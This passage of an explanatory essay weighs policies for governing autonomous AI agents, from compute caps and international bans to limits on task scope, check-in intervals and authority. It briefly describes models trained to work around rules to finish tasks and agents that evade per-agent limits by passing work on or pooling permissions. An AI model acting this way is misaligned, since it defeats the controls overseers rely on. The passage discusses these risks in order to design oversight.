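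Aguirre proposes capping the computation used to train a model at 10²⁷ operations, and the speed at which the model can run. Governments could monitor compliance by tracking advanced chips. But most of the Claude models released in 2026 needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the training cap alone would allow agents at least as capable as today's, and it would become weaker every year as algorithms improve. Governments would therefore need to monitor how companies use AI as well as how they train it.

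AI companies could report how long their systems work without human input, how many run at once, and what they have permission to do. Inspectors would also need access to the companies' internal systems, because the companies want agents for their own research. And governments would have to restrict the publication of powerful models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone who downloads the weights can turn the model into an agent, and nobody can recall the copies.

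Such rules would have to be international. In an interview with BNN Bloomberg, *‘We’re losing control,’ Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio warns* (2026), Bengio calls for guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. Software is much easier to copy than enriched uranium, but a state needs large data centres to run thousands of advanced agents, and these are harder to hide.

Even an imperfect ban could reduce the danger if it stopped the largest deployments. One person with one illegal agent is a much smaller threat than a company with 10,000. But by late 2026, governments would have to take away products that many people use every day, which is politically harder than preventing a new product from launching. Rival states could also gain by refusing to impose a ban.

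### Autonomy within limits

A less drastic policy would allow agents but limit their tasks, time or authority. Karnofsky proposed something like this in 2012, with people ceasing to review a particular step only after experiments showed that it worked as intended. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* likewise suggests giving an agent narrow knowledge, restricting its actions and preventing it from planning far ahead.

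Limiting an autonomous system to certain tasks already works in driving. A Waymo car needs no driver, but it can't do anything except drive. The same limits would remove more of the benefit in office work, because much of an agent's value there comes from handling whatever task its user has.

Limiting how long agents work between checks can preserve much of the labour saving. If an agent has to stop every hour for a five-minute check, one person can supervise 12 agents, compared with one under constant supervision. If each agent works for eight hours and then needs a 15-minute check, one person can supervise 32. These savings disappear if checking an hour's work takes an hour.

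Limits on authority may sacrifice the least benefit. If agents needed approval only for actions that appear irreversible, a person would have to review about eight of every 1,000 actions in Anthropic's data. But someone has to identify these actions correctly beforehand, and a series of harmless-looking steps can still lead to serious damage.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026, is a recent example of limits on an AI's authority. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Microsoft's models would have to accept being shut down and would have to fail at a task rather than work around the rules.

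Such a code addresses the behaviour that Bengio describes, but trial-and-error training may work against it by rewarding models that finish the task. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it published it, and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027. It is too early to tell whether models will follow these rules when breaking them would help them succeed.

Limits on individual agents can also fail when agents work together. An agent that has to stop after an hour could pass its unfinished work to another, and several agents with narrow permissions could combine them to do what none could do alone. Developers would need to apply the limits to the whole group working on a task, including any new agents the group starts.
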